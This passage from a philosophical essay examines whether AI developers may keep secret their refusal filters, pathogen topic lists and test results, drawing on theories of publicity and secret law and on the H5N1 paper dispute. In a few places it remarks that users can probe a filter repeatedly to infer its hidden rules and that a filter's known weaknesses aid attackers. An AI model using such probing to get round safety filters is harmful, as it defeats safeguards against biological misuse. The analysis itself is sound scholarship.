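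Defenders of publicity can concede both cases and limit their claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version in which a standard need not be public when it burdens people little compared with the good it does. As the burden grows, publicity matters more. Without a clear standard, conscientious people may sacrifice more than they owe, and those who make large sacrifices may reasonably want to know that others aren't taking advantage of them.

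This concession favours the developer less than it first appears to, because we should weigh the harm and benefit of each entry in the filter. The filter as a whole stops some questions and may prevent an epidemic, but a mistaken entry sets the vaccine researcher back months and prevents nothing. Someone has to be able to find such entries, and they can't do that by pointing to the general danger of epidemics.

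Cohen's examples also differ from the filter in ways that limit their use to a developer. The wartime ethos was vague, but nobody hid it, and everyone knew that everyone else was supposed to do his bit. People also applied it to themselves, so a person who honestly tried to comply had done what justice required. The filter blocks the researcher's question whether or not she asks it in good faith.

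Cohen's argument is more helpful to the developer on thresholds. A threshold such as "significant help to novices" can't be exact, and a company that tests its models honestly and errs on the side of caution has done much of what anyone could ask. But neighbours in wartime could watch one another's efforts, while outsiders learn about a developer's efforts mostly from its own reports.

### Kogelmann's case for government in the dark

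Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government: The Pathologies of Publicity* is a more general attack on the value of openness. In the chapter *Publicity and the Rule of Law* (2021), he treats the publicity of law as a restriction on the authorities, who may hold a person accountable for breaking a law only if she was aware that it regulated her conduct. He rejects two accounts held by other theorists, one that people must know the law they are subject to and the other that it is enough if they can look it up.

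On this view, a developer could keep its topic list secret as long as it punished nobody for asking about a listed topic. A refusal inconveniences the user but carries no blame. Suspending a researcher's account because she had asked about several listed topics in a week would be different, since she might have known that the prohibition regulated her conduct but not that the list did.

Kogelmann's principle is attractive as a minimum because it would rule out penalties for touching hidden entries without requiring the developer to reveal any of them. But it covers too little to replace Rawls's condition. A block can harm the researcher more than a small fine would, and she has the same interest in knowing whether it is justified. A government that quietly prevented people from publishing certain books, without ever prosecuting an author, would not be holding anyone accountable for breaking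 a law, but few people would call its rules public.

Openness can also do damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several cases, including the convention that wrote the American constitution behind closed doors. James Madison, who took part, thought that delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to keep their first opinions. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage studied whether central banks should publish the minutes of their board meetings, and found that publication made experts less willing to dissent because they were concerned about their careers.

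These findings are a good reason not to broadcast the meeting at which a developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. A junior biologist may be more willing to contradict the head of research if nobody outside will read what she said. Rawls's condition allows private meetings, but it rules out never telling outsiders which rule was adopted or why. A developer can deliberate in private and then publish its decision and the reasons for it, as a central bank can.

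### Where withheld test results fail

A developer that publishes its prohibition and the definition of its threshold mostly meets the first level of publicity, because users know the rule and know that others can read it too.

Secrecy about test results causes trouble at the second level, shared factual beliefs. In the pathogen example, the belief that the model helps novices justifies the filter, and that belief rests on the developer's own test. If the developer announces only that the model has crossed the threshold, the researcher knows that a rule is in force but has to take the developer's word for the fact that supports it. She may believe the claim, but she does not share the belief in Rawls's sense, because she couldn't have reached it by any method open to her.

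At the second level, Rawls was talking about general beliefs, such as those of economics and psychology. One company's test of one model is closer to the evidence in a court case. On a strict reading, the second level would cover only broad claims, for example that AI systems can help untrained people do dangerous biology. But that level is meant to let people judge whether a rule deserves acceptance, and a researcher can't judge this filter from the broad claim alone, because the model she uses might give novices no help at all.

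The second level also doesn't require the developer to publish everything. Very few people who believe the results of a vaccine trial have examined the data; they believe the results because independent scientists can examine the data and say publicly if something is wrong. A developer can come close to this by publishing its scores and methods, even if it withholds the test questions and the model's answers. A test result therefore fails at the second level to the extent that independent experts can't check it.

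The third level, the full justification, has to explain why the threshold is significant help rather than slight help, and how many blocked vaccine questions are worth accepting to stop one attacker. These are judgements about risk and fairness, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from reading them. Yet the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did poorly on stating how much risk the company would tolerate. Security concerns do little to explain this. Developers may not have worked out their answers, or may prefer not to commit to a number.

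### Does the condition bind a private company?

Rawls applied his condition to principles for the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, its courts and the main institutions of its economy. He didn't apply it directly to the internal rules of churches, universities or firms, although those rules must stay within limits set by principles of justice. A follower of Rawls could therefore say that SB 53 has to be public but a company's topic list doesn't.

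Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, takes a broader view. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) starts with power, regardless of who holds it, and one of its opening examples of a decision that might need explaining is which prompts ChatGPT will refuse. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Some governments and companies use computational systems to govern people.
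2. To govern people is to have power over them, which is presumptively in tension with their freedom, with their equality and with their control over their common life.
3. To remove this tension, those who govern must pursue justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to govern.
4. They do not follow proper procedures or have the right to govern unless people can find out whether they do.
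5. Reasonably competent members of the community must therefore be able to determine that whoever governs them does so legitimately and with proper authority.
6. They can determine this only if those who govern can explain their decisions.

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same in return. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Premise 2 holds even for a wise and kind ruler, because his subjects still depend on his will. A good enough end can override the objection to power, but only if no less objectionable means would achieve it, and even then something regrettable remains. A developer that cites the danger of epidemics to justify secrecy would therefore have to show that it could not achieve the same safety with less secrecy.

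The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Lazar defends it partly on the ground that nobody can hold an official to a procedure without being able to tell whether he followed it. To make the case about the right to govern, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to fine people for littering. A computer picks them at random and tells only those it picked, and no one keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she didn't drop. The residents decided to have constables, but this man can't prove that he is one. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority over her.

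The example is persuasive about authority, but Lazar's claim about equality is more doubtful. He argues that people who can't tell whether others treat them as equals are not being treated as equals, because relations between people consist partly in how they understand them. But an examiner who marks scripts fairly and never shows anyone his notes seems to have treated the candidates equally. They may be entitled to check his marking, but it is still fair if they can't. Premise 4 can survive this objection because accountability and authorization support it without the claim about equality.

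Lazar concludes that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. They can often explain a whole decision system instead of each decision, and they need only be able to give the explanation when asked. Citizens need only enough information to judge whether the power is legitimate, so they don't have to understand how a neural network works.

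He also considers the objection that some systems stop working once people know how they work. He replies that this is mainly a reason not to explain the system to the people who would game it. An army doesn't explain its AI-assisted decisions to the enemy, but it should explain them, in a secure setting, to representatives of the citizens it protects. On this model, a developer would show its topic list to a public body but not to the vaccine researcher. She would have to rely on other people to notice that her topic doesn't belong on the list, although she may know more about it than they do.

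### Refusals as product decisions

A company might answer that it isn't governing anybody. It sells a product and has decided that the product won't do certain things. A hardware shop that stops selling a corrosive acid has not made a law, and a customer who wants the acid can try another shop.

Lazar's standards for governing power apply only where someone governs, so a defender of his argument has to show that refusals are more than product decisions. Lazar distinguishes three ways of exercising power. Public authorities exercise it in the community's name, and ordinary businesses exercise it with the community's permission. Between them are companies that act on the community's behalf, doing something the public could have asked a government to do. Social media companies do this when they enforce laws on copyright or hate speech, as do companies that step in to police an area where the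 state has made no rules or doesn't enforce them.

This suggests that a developer can play two different roles when its model refuses a request. It is deciding what sort of product to sell when the model declines to write a rude poem, but when the model declines to help with a pathogen, the developer is protecting people who are not its customers from a danger that governments normally deal with. The hardware shop also plays the second role when it refuses to sell someone bomb ingredients, but one shop controls very little of what people can buy.

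The second part of the reply concerns how much each company controls. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, counts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with search engines and social networks, among the systems through which people now deal with one another. He adds that AI companies provide their models to other businesses, which adapt them for their own products. A refusal built into the original model may then reappear in a program for planning laboratory work, whose user may not know which company's model it runs on.

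Software concentrates power for the same reason. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to inform pretrial detention decisions. Previously, nobody outside the legislatures and courts could influence bail decisions in many places at once. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling his engineers to change its definition of fairness. Similarly, a developer that adds one topic to its list changes what researchers in many countries can do on the same day.

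How much it helps customers to be able to go elsewhere depends on their alternatives. Lazar argues that consent to a company's terms has little moral effect when a person has no reasonable alternative, or when the burdens fall partly on others. The company would have little power over the researcher if she could do the same work with a model on her own computer, or without AI, because she would hardly depend on the company. But if every competing laboratory uses a leading model and she can't, she has lost something she can't easily replace.

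So the condition does apply to developers, but weakly to a small company whose product has many substitutes and strongly to one whose model a whole field relies on. Lazar also says legitimacy comes in degrees. Rawls's division between the basic structure and everything else is simpler, but it leaves out companies whose rules many people can't avoid.

### Whether transparency gives citizens any power

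Even if a developer has to be open, citizens may not gain much from its openness. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk examines two popular ways of explaining algorithmic decisions and finds that both tend to give power to people other than citizens. She writes about governments, but much of her argument applies to companies.

One way to explain a decision is to tell the person what would have changed it. An immigration office might tell an applicant that it would have approved her application if she had more money in the bank. Pamuk grants that this helps her get what she wants, but it also leads her to adjust her life to a system whose reasons she can't examine. With a topic list, this method can also help people misuse the system. Telling users that their request would have been answered without its third step is useful to a vaccine researcher, but even more useful to an attacker.

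The other method is to publish as much as possible about how the system works. Most citizens cannot understand this material, so they depend on experts to interpret it. Those experts have their own interests and often work for the companies that build the systems. Pamuk's example is a tool that officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use to estimate the risk that a child will be harmed at home. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased against black families or poor ones, and no public process has settled the question. Although the county had been unusually open, the families with the most at stake still had no part in the debate.

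Readers of a frontier developer's safety reports are in a similar position. The reports are long and technical, and most people learn what is in them from evaluators or journalists. Some evaluators rely on the developer for access to its unpublished evidence. Pamuk thinks transparency is better than total opacity and can help experts find errors, but she argues that it doesn't by itself enable citizens to hold anyone responsible.

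She recommends a "system-level justification", in which the people who run a system explain what they wanted it to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it. Britain showed how this can work in 2020, when the government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades instead. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the results close to those of earlier years. People could connect those aims with the outcome, and they were furious. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

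Pamuk uses this case against Lazar. The algorithm was properly authorized, followed rules and did not discriminate on any ground the law forbids, so it met the procedural standards Lazar lists. People objected that it was unfair to state schools, which was a political judgement. Pamuk thinks his approach is too "forensic", meaning that it checks power against standards fixed in advance when citizens should be arguing about those standards. This criticism is slightly unfair to Lazar, who also requires that power serve justified ends, so he could have condemned the algorithm on that ground. But he says much more about how citizens could check procedures than how they could dispute ends, and she is right that the dispute over ends is often the one people care about.

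Her proposal suits the topic list rather well. A developer could say how many legitimate questions it will block for each dangerous one it stops, how it measured the filter's mistakes, and which kinds of researchers get the most refusals. None of this would tell an attacker which topics are on the list. Anthropic's figure for how far it reduced its biology blocks is a small part of this justification, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks stop legitimate work.

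Pamuk admits that a justification helps citizens only if they are attentive and can punish bad answers. In Britain, officials answered to ministers, and ministers to voters. A developer's executives don't answer to the researcher, and if she can't easily do without their model, she can't punish them by taking her business elsewhere. Her remaining option is to persuade lawmakers to act, and to do that she must at least know that the filter exists and roughly how much it hinders people like her.

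## Secret law and the difference between conduct rules and decision rules

Rawls asked what citizens should know about the principles behind their institutions. Legal philosophers have asked a similar question about ordinary laws, some of which governments have kept secret. Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*, listed eight principles that a system of rules must satisfy to count as law. One is promulgation, which means making the laws known to the people they govern. A law can guide people only if they can find out what it requires. A ruler who punishes people under a secret code uses force on them without guiding them. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, notes that even Fuller thought a government might sometimes have to "bow to grim necessity" and keep a law secret.

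Promulgation doesn't require anybody to read the law. Very few people have read the rules on labelling cheese, but those rules are obscure rather than secret, because a cheesemaker who needs them can look them up. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone went further and held that a statute needed no formal promulgation, since every man in England was, in the eyes of the law, present in Parliament through his representatives. This fiction doesn't help cheesemakers, whether or not they can find the rules. Obscurity becomes a problem when it prevents people with an obvious interest in the information from finding it, as it would if a government banned home cheesemaking in an appendix to the fishing regulations.

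By this distinction a developer's usage policy is at most obscure, while the topic list in the pathogen example is secret.

### What secret law does to the people under it

Manes, an American law professor, counts as law any general rule that officials treat as binding, whether it is called an "opinion", "manual" or "memorandum". Such a law is secret if the public has no official access to it, even if judges and members of Congress do. An order about one case is not a law in this sense. Few people object when a judge seals a particular search warrant, but people would object strongly if the rules on when police may search a house were secret.

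His best example of the harm to individuals is the American system of terrorist watch lists. The government had reportedly listed about 680,000 people as "known or suspected terrorists", thousands of them citizens or permanent residents. Those on the No-Fly List could not board a plane in the United States, and others faced longer questioning or worse. For years the government disclosed only that officials needed a "reasonable suspicion" to list someone. It would not say what they had to suspect the person of or what would get a name removed. Journalists published the leaked rulebook in 2014.

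An FBI agent misunderstood a form and put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List by mistake. The government fought her lawsuit through two appeals, and the mistake came to light only at trial, eight years after she sued. An official required to explain the listing to her at the start would probably have found the error in an afternoon. Manes also thinks the lists have deterred people, especially American Muslims, from lawful activities because nobody could tell what might attract suspicion.

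Another of his cases shows how secrecy can spoil public debate even when the text of a law is public. Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the FBI to obtain "tangible things" relevant to an authorized investigation, but a court that sits in secret had interpreted those words to let the National Security Agency collect the records of essentially all domestic telephone calls. When the section came up for renewal in 2010 and 2011, civil liberties groups campaigned against it because they were worried about the privacy of library records. Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the Act's sponsors, later said that he would not have voted to renew it if he had known how the government was using it. Congress narrowed the law only after Edward Snowden leaked the interpretation.

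The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whom Manes quotes, has a more basic objection. Rulers claim a right to rule through law, as opposed to "mere thuggish control", and they undermine that claim when they keep the law secret. This objection applies even to a secret law that treats everyone well. It has less force against a company, which seldom claims a right to rule anyone. The harms of the watch lists carry over to companies more easily. A user whose account OpenAI has restricted on unpublished grounds has a milder version of the problem that a traveller had when she knew only that somebody had a reasonable suspicion about her.

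### Why enforcers hide the exact line

Governments defend secret rules on several grounds, and the one closest to a developer's is that people who knew the rule would get around it.

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Cashiers can apply this bright-line rule without judgement, and honest customers know which transactions will be reported. But a drug dealer with $27,000 also knows the limit and can make three deposits of $9,000 on different days. Congress has made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, but the police can enforce that law only if somebody notices the splitting. Banks therefore also have to report patterns that look suspicious, and they may not tell the customer about the report. If a bank announced that it reported anyone who made three deposits of more than $8,000 in a month, the dealer would deposit $7,900 at a time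 instead.

Tax authorities have the same problem. Manes mentions the internal guidance that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to decide whom to audit. Suppose the guidance flagged everyone who claimed to have given more than 20% of their income to charity. If the IRS published the figure, cheats would claim 19%. So enforcers often have a public threshold for what the law requires and a secret one for deciding where to look for people who have broken it.

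Manes accepts that the worry about evasion can be real but thinks it "proves too much", since publishing almost any rule helps somebody evade it. Nearly every American police force publishes its use-of-force policy, although a suspect could exploit it. Some smugglers will leave their laptops at home if they know that customs officers may copy hard drives, but the government still can't keep that power secret. He argues that secrecy is justified only if the activity is especially easy to circumvent, knowing the rule actually helps people circumvent it, and the evasion threatens the government's ability to do the job at all, rather than just making it slightly harder. Even then, someone has to weigh the benefit of secrecy against its harm.

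A developer's general ban on helping with pathogens does not meet these requirements. The topic list comes much closer, since it is detailed and Manes thinks detailed rules are the most likely to help an evader. Whether evasion would ruin the filter or only weaken it depends on what other safeguards the developer has.

Manes also suggests judging each secret law by how directly it affects the public, how far it departs from what people would expect, how much detail the government withholds, how long the secrecy will last, and how few people know. The topic list does well on detail, since the developer can publish everything except the entries. It does badly on duration, because a technique may remain dangerous for decades, and on its effect on the public, because it stops users directly. It would also do badly on expectations if it covered routine vaccine work, since a virologist would expect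 it to cover ways of making a virus spread faster but not that.

### Secrecy at different stages, and about different things

Woods (2018), in *The Transparency Tax*, divides transparency about a law into four parts: what it requires, why it exists, who knows about it and who is behind it. A town may put up a stop sign for safety or because local shopkeepers want more people on foot, but drivers know exactly what the sign requires either way. Woods's "tax" is the support a law loses when its makers must state what it stands for, since people who would accept the same rule for different reasons may then be unable to agree on it. He concludes that lawmakers can usually be completely open about what a law requires without losing much support, because the losses come mostly from openness about its reasons and backers.

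A developer is in the opposite position, because it can disclose its reasons with little risk but not the entries on its list. Woods's conclusion doesn't settle what the developer should do with the list, since he is considering political consequences while the developer is concerned about attackers.

He also distinguishes secrecy in making a law from secrecy in enforcing it. Negotiators might reasonably seal the records of treaty talks for twenty years, but that wouldn't entitle a criminal court to hide its reasons for a sentence. Some people believe no benefit from secrecy could morally justify violating due process in such a trial. The case for letting a developer deliberate in private therefore doesn't extend to unexplained refusals.

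Each stage also involves a choice between rules and standards. "Do not exceed 60 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. Lawmakers often find a standard easier to agree on, and officials find a rule easier to apply. Woods warns that a preference for openness at one stage doesn't automatically favour either rules or standards.

But a standard has the advantage that people can't evade it by staying just under a limit. The law against splitting deposits depends on the depositor's purpose, so the dealer gains nothing from knowing the law. A developer's usage policy also works as a standard and is equally safe to publish. The filter in the pathogen example needs something closer to a bright line, because it has to act on the words of a request and can't reliably identify the person's purpose. If a better filter could judge the purpose of a whole conversation, its developer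 might need to keep less of it secret.

Some secrecy can also end once the event it protects is over. The police can't advertise a sting operation beforehand, but they can explain it afterwards. Woods calls a commitment to disclose later a "sunrise" provision, the opposite of a sunset clause. A topic list has no obvious point at which disclosure becomes safe, because the next attacker could use an entry just as well as the last attacker could. The developer could still publish the topics it has removed from the list, since it has already decided that people may ask about them.

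### Two audiences for one law

Enforcers who keep a threshold secret give the public and officials different instructions. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, examines when the two can differ. He begins with Jeremy Bentham's remark that a law against theft is really two laws: "Let no man steal", and an order to the judge to have convicted thieves hanged. The first is a conduct rule, which tells the public what they may do. The second is a decision rule, which tells those who apply conduct rules how to decide cases.

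Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, thought the conduct rule was superfluous because the instruction to the judge already implies it. H. L. A. Hart replied that Kelsen then couldn't explain the difference between a fine and a tax. Both take money from people, but only the person who pays a fine has broken a rule. Dan-Cohen agrees that the law needs both kinds of rule, and adds that logic doesn't require them to match, so whether they should is a moral and practical question.

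To separate conduct rules from decision rules, he imagines "acoustic separation", in which the public and officials are in separate soundproof rooms and each group hears only its own rules. Suppose a man robs a shop because a gangster has threatened to kill his daughter. Lawmakers want to discourage robbery most firmly when the temptation is greatest, but it seems unfair to punish someone for giving in to a threat that the judge might have given in to as well. With acoustic separation, lawmakers can deter the robbery and still avoid the unfair punishment. The public hears "do not rob", with no mention of threats, while judges hear that they must not punish people who acted under duress. In the real world, people may learn of the defence and resist threats a little less.

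Dan-Cohen thinks real legal systems partly achieve this separation, often without anyone planning it. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Conduct Rules and Decision Rules* (2003) gives an example. Judges may announce that ignorance of the law is no excuse, which encourages everyone to learn the law, but then excuse an ignorant defendant because the crime's mental element included knowing the legal position. Most people hear the slogan, but only lawyers follow the technical reason for the exception.

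He concludes that sending different messages to the two audiences is compatible with the rule of law, but he denies that this makes it legitimate, and he thinks some of the moral dilemma is inescapable. His cases are easiest to accept when the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one, because people are unlikely to complain about escaping a punishment they expected.

Woods reports a stricter test from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who would accept acoustic separation only if it makes the policy better, officials justify it publicly and citizens can evaluate it. Bentham's idea of a pretended death penalty fails this test. Officials would announce that they had hanged a criminal but secretly send him into hiding, so citizens would be evaluating a policy that did not exist.

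### Judged by a rule one cannot know

One objection to hidden decision rules is that people are judged by standards they can't know. Gowder argues in *The Rule of Law and Equality* that officials who use such standards set themselves above everyone else. He says that officials who coerce someone must make the rules they rely on available to her, explain on reasonable request how those rules apply to her, and let her argue about it.

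This objection applies even to lenient secret rules. If the man who robbed the shop has never heard of the defence of duress, he may not think the gangster worth mentioning, or he may plead guilty. Keeping the defence secret was supposed to let the judge show mercy, but it would then prevent the man from receiving it. When the hidden rule is harsher than the public one, he has the same difficulty and is also treated more harshly than the published law led him to expect.

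Gowder applies his principle only to states. A state claims that people are obliged to obey it, and they usually can't resist it or turn to anyone else for protection. A software company has less power, but it could meet part of the principle by telling the researcher that a filter had stopped her and hearing her argument, without showing her the list.

### Is a refusal trigger a decision rule?

A developer's usage policy is a conduct rule, since it tells users what they may not seek help with. A refusal trigger looks like the matching decision rule, because it governs how the filter handles a request and is not addressed to the public. If the comparison held, a developer could say that its list of triggers was no more sinister than the guidance the IRS gives its auditors.

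One difference is whether the hidden rule is more lenient or stricter than the public one. Suppose the speed limit is 60, and the police have private instructions to stop nobody driving below 68. They have a good reason not to publish that figure, because drivers would soon treat 68 as the limit. A driver who learns of it has no complaint. Now suppose the instructions are to fine everyone driving above 55. A driver going 57 is fined despite obeying the posted limit. The vaccine researcher is in the same position, because she followed the published policy and the filter stopped her anyway.

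The filter also acts before anyone has done anything wrong. In Dan-Cohen's account, a judge who punishes a thief follows a decision rule that applies only if someone has broken the rule against stealing. The filter blocks a request because of its topic, whether or not the person is breaking the usage policy. In this respect it is more like a locked cabinet in a pharmacy than a judge. That partly favours the developer, because locking a cabinet doesn't accuse anyone, and punishing someone after an epidemic would be far too late. But the researcher is refused without the kind of hearing a defendant gets before a judge decides.

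Even a good filter will mostly stop innocent people. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and the filter catches 90% of attackers' requests while wrongly blocking 1% of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block about 1,000 innocent ones and, on average, 0.9 from attackers. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever attackers are very rare. A criminal court that convicted a thousand innocent people for each guilty one would be a scandal. A filter with the same ratio may still be worth having, because a refusal does much less harm than a prison sentence and an epidemic does much more harm than a theft. The filter's defenders therefore can't justify it by comparing it to a court, and have to argue directly that the refusals are worth it.

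There is also less acoustic separation. Dan-Cohen wondered in a footnote whether people in his imaginary world might guess the decision rules from the pattern of outcomes. Courts produce outcomes slowly, but a filter responds to anyone within seconds, so users can test it repeatedly and try to infer its decision rules.

As a developer might point out, a refusal is like a tax on the researcher, since it carries no blame and falls on people who have done nothing wrong. But governments publish their taxes, and a secret tax would be at least as objectionable as a secret fine.

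### The limit on a hidden rule

The cases suggest that a hidden rule may make the public rule harder to evade but must not forbid more than the public rule does.

The IRS's secret audit criteria meet the publicity condition. They determine only whose return an auditor will examine, and what that person owes still depends on the published tax code. An honest taxpayer loses some time but pays no extra tax. A bank's hidden criteria for suspicious deposits also meet the condition, as long as they lead only to a report. They would not if the bank secretly refused all cash deposits above $8,000. The watch lists failed because people who had obeyed every law they could read found that they couldn't fly. The secret interpretation of section 215 failed in a slightly different way. It expanded what the government could do and forbade citizens nothing, but people could no longer learn from the published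 statute what the government was doing.

The reason for the condition, which goes back to Fuller, is that a public rule can guide people only if obeying it is enough to keep them out of trouble. If a hidden rule forbids more, someone can obey the public rule and still be caught, so the public rule is misleading. But if the hidden rule only helps officials find people who broke the public one, those who obey lose little by not knowing it. People trying to evade the public rule do lose something, but they have no claim to be told how to avoid getting caught.

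On this condition the topic list fails if its refusals are final, because it blocks vaccine questions that the usage policy permits. The developer could reply that every method of enforcement makes mistakes. But a block on permitted work is a mistake only if the developer corrects it after learning of it, and otherwise it is a second rule. Deliberately setting a speed camera below the posted limit lowers the limit in practice, and a developer that knowingly blocks a wide band of harmless questions for safety's sake is doing much the same. Anthropic's loosening of its biology blocks suggests that such a band can be very wide.

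A developer may have good reasons to refuse more than its public rule says, since some dangerous questions look exactly like harmless ones. It can widen the public rule to match, for example by saying, "We also refuse many legitimate questions in virology, because we cannot distinguish them from dangerous ones." Researchers could then make other plans before starting a project, and the statement would reveal almost nothing to attackers.

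This remedy is open to abuse, because a developer could publish "we may refuse any request" and never break the condition. Such a rule would fail Rawls's demand that rules be determinate, because a virologist couldn't use it to predict anything. The published rule has to be specific enough for her to tell roughly which parts of her work are at risk of refusal. Even then, the condition only ensures that the hidden rule stays within the public one, not that the public rule is fair, though people can at least argue about a rule they can read.

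The developer's other option is to make a refusal more like an audit. It would use the hidden list to select requests for closer review and the published policy to decide them. A researcher who showed that her work was legitimate would get her answer. The verification programmes for life-science organisations partly do this, though they may leave out scientists who work alone. Delay also matters, because an exemption is of little use to a researcher whose grant has run out.

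OpenAI's stricter limits for higher-risk accounts are harder to reconcile with the publicity condition, because two people can read the same policy and ask the same question, yet only one gets an answer. OpenAI could fix much of this by publishing the kinds of behaviour that lead to the stricter limits, such as repeated attempts to get past refusals, while keeping the exact score or count secret. The count would then be like the pattern of deposits that a bank keeps hidden. Telling each person that her account is restricted would be fairer still, but it would also let an attacker know when to open a new one.

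The researcher can't check whether any developer meets the condition, because she can see only one of the two rules. Someone with access to both would have to compare them.

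## The security case for withholding information

A developer that refuses to publish its topic list claims that attackers would use the list. Kant, Rawls and the legal philosophers help show what follows if the claim is true, but not whether it is. That depends on what attackers already know, what they would do if they knew more, and what everyone else loses when the information stays hidden.

### Information hazards

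In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A fake recipe for a virus might also hurt somebody, but it isn't an information hazard because it is false. Many of the types he lists, such as the risk of learning how a film ends, have no bearing on AI safeguards.

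In the pathogen example, the model's best answers on the test are a data hazard, since they contain details that an attacker could follow. Bostrom's own example of a data hazard is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is dangerous even without such details. For example, once one country had exploded a nuclear bomb, physicists everywhere knew that a bomb was possible and that their own efforts might succeed.

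The topic list is mainly an attention hazard. Even if every topic on it is already in a textbook, publishing the list would shorten an attacker's search through the many ways to do harm.

Bostrom also classifies hazards by who gains. Information that strengthens an enemy is an enemy hazard, and information that lets a rival firm copy a company's work is an intellectual property hazard. A company has reasons to guard against both, but a leak to a competitor rarely endangers anyone outside the company.

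An information hazard isn't necessarily something to hide. A railway timetable is one, since a bomber could use it to find the most crowded train, but railways publish timetables because passengers need them. Bostrom thinks the best response in many cases is to do nothing. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, as it did when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls "rather dull", and it became a bestseller.

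### The argument for secrecy

The developer's argument has five premises.

1. Publishing the information would give attackers something they lack.
2. Some attackers would use it.
3. The added harm would be large.
4. The public would lose less by being unable to scrutinize the information.
5. No narrower measure, such as publishing part of the information or showing it to a few outsiders, would do.

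If all five claims are true, the developer should keep the information secret. A critic has to deny at least one of them, and which one she can deny depends on what the information is.

The security argument does not justify withholding the definition of a threshold, because attackers would learn almost nothing from it. It is much harder to decide whether to withhold the topic list and the test material, and the best precedent is a dispute about influenza.

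### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people. It killed more than half of those who caught it but did not spread from one person to another (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In 2011 two teams altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier, who led the team in Rotterdam, submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

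The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on biological research that could be misused, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication, but in December 2011 it voted unanimously to recommend redaction. CIDRAP News reported in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. It was less worried about accidents in laboratories that might copy the work.

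In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard. Attackers would still learn that bird flu could become able to spread between mammals, but health officials needed to know that too.

In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. The authors revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications.

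NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New information also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. If the United States withheld details, other countries might think it was hiding health information and cooperate less.

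The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper gave immediate and direct help to anyone who wanted to misuse it, since his altered virus appeared to be as deadly as the original. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They objected less to Kawaoka's paper because he had used a less virulent strain.

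In April, Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

The board may have reversed its decision partly because it had first overestimated the danger, but its options had also changed. It originally planned for vetted experts to receive the full data and methods. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials decided this was too difficult, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the meeting was designed to reach its result. He thought it included too many flu researchers with an interest in publication, and that the secret security briefing was close to useless.

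Amy Patterson, an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that the board had judged the revised papers, not the originals, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. But she didn't claim that the plan for restricted access had been workable. Discussions had concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, if at all.

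All 18 voting members had read the same papers and could question the authors, but they still disagreed about whether one paper would help somebody make a weapon. A developer that decides alone whether its topic list is dangerous is unlikely to be more reliable.

### What attackers would gain and whether they would use it

How much an attacker gains from information depends on what he can already do. Bostrom points out that a well-prepared person may need only a general idea, since he can work out the details. This suggests that hiding details protects mainly against less skilled attackers. Suppose a developer announces that its model can help with a technique but withholds the instructions the model gave. A student with basic training is hardly any closer to a weapon, but a team of experienced virologists may have learned something useful. So withholding test answers should do more to stop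 the people described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold than the well-funded teams described in CB-2.

The topic list would probably be most useful to someone who knows enough biology to follow up an entry but not enough to have thought of it. A novice could not do much with most of the entries, and a leading expert could have written them without help. The known weaknesses of a filter are useful to attackers at every level of expertise, because exploiting them requires no knowledge of biology.

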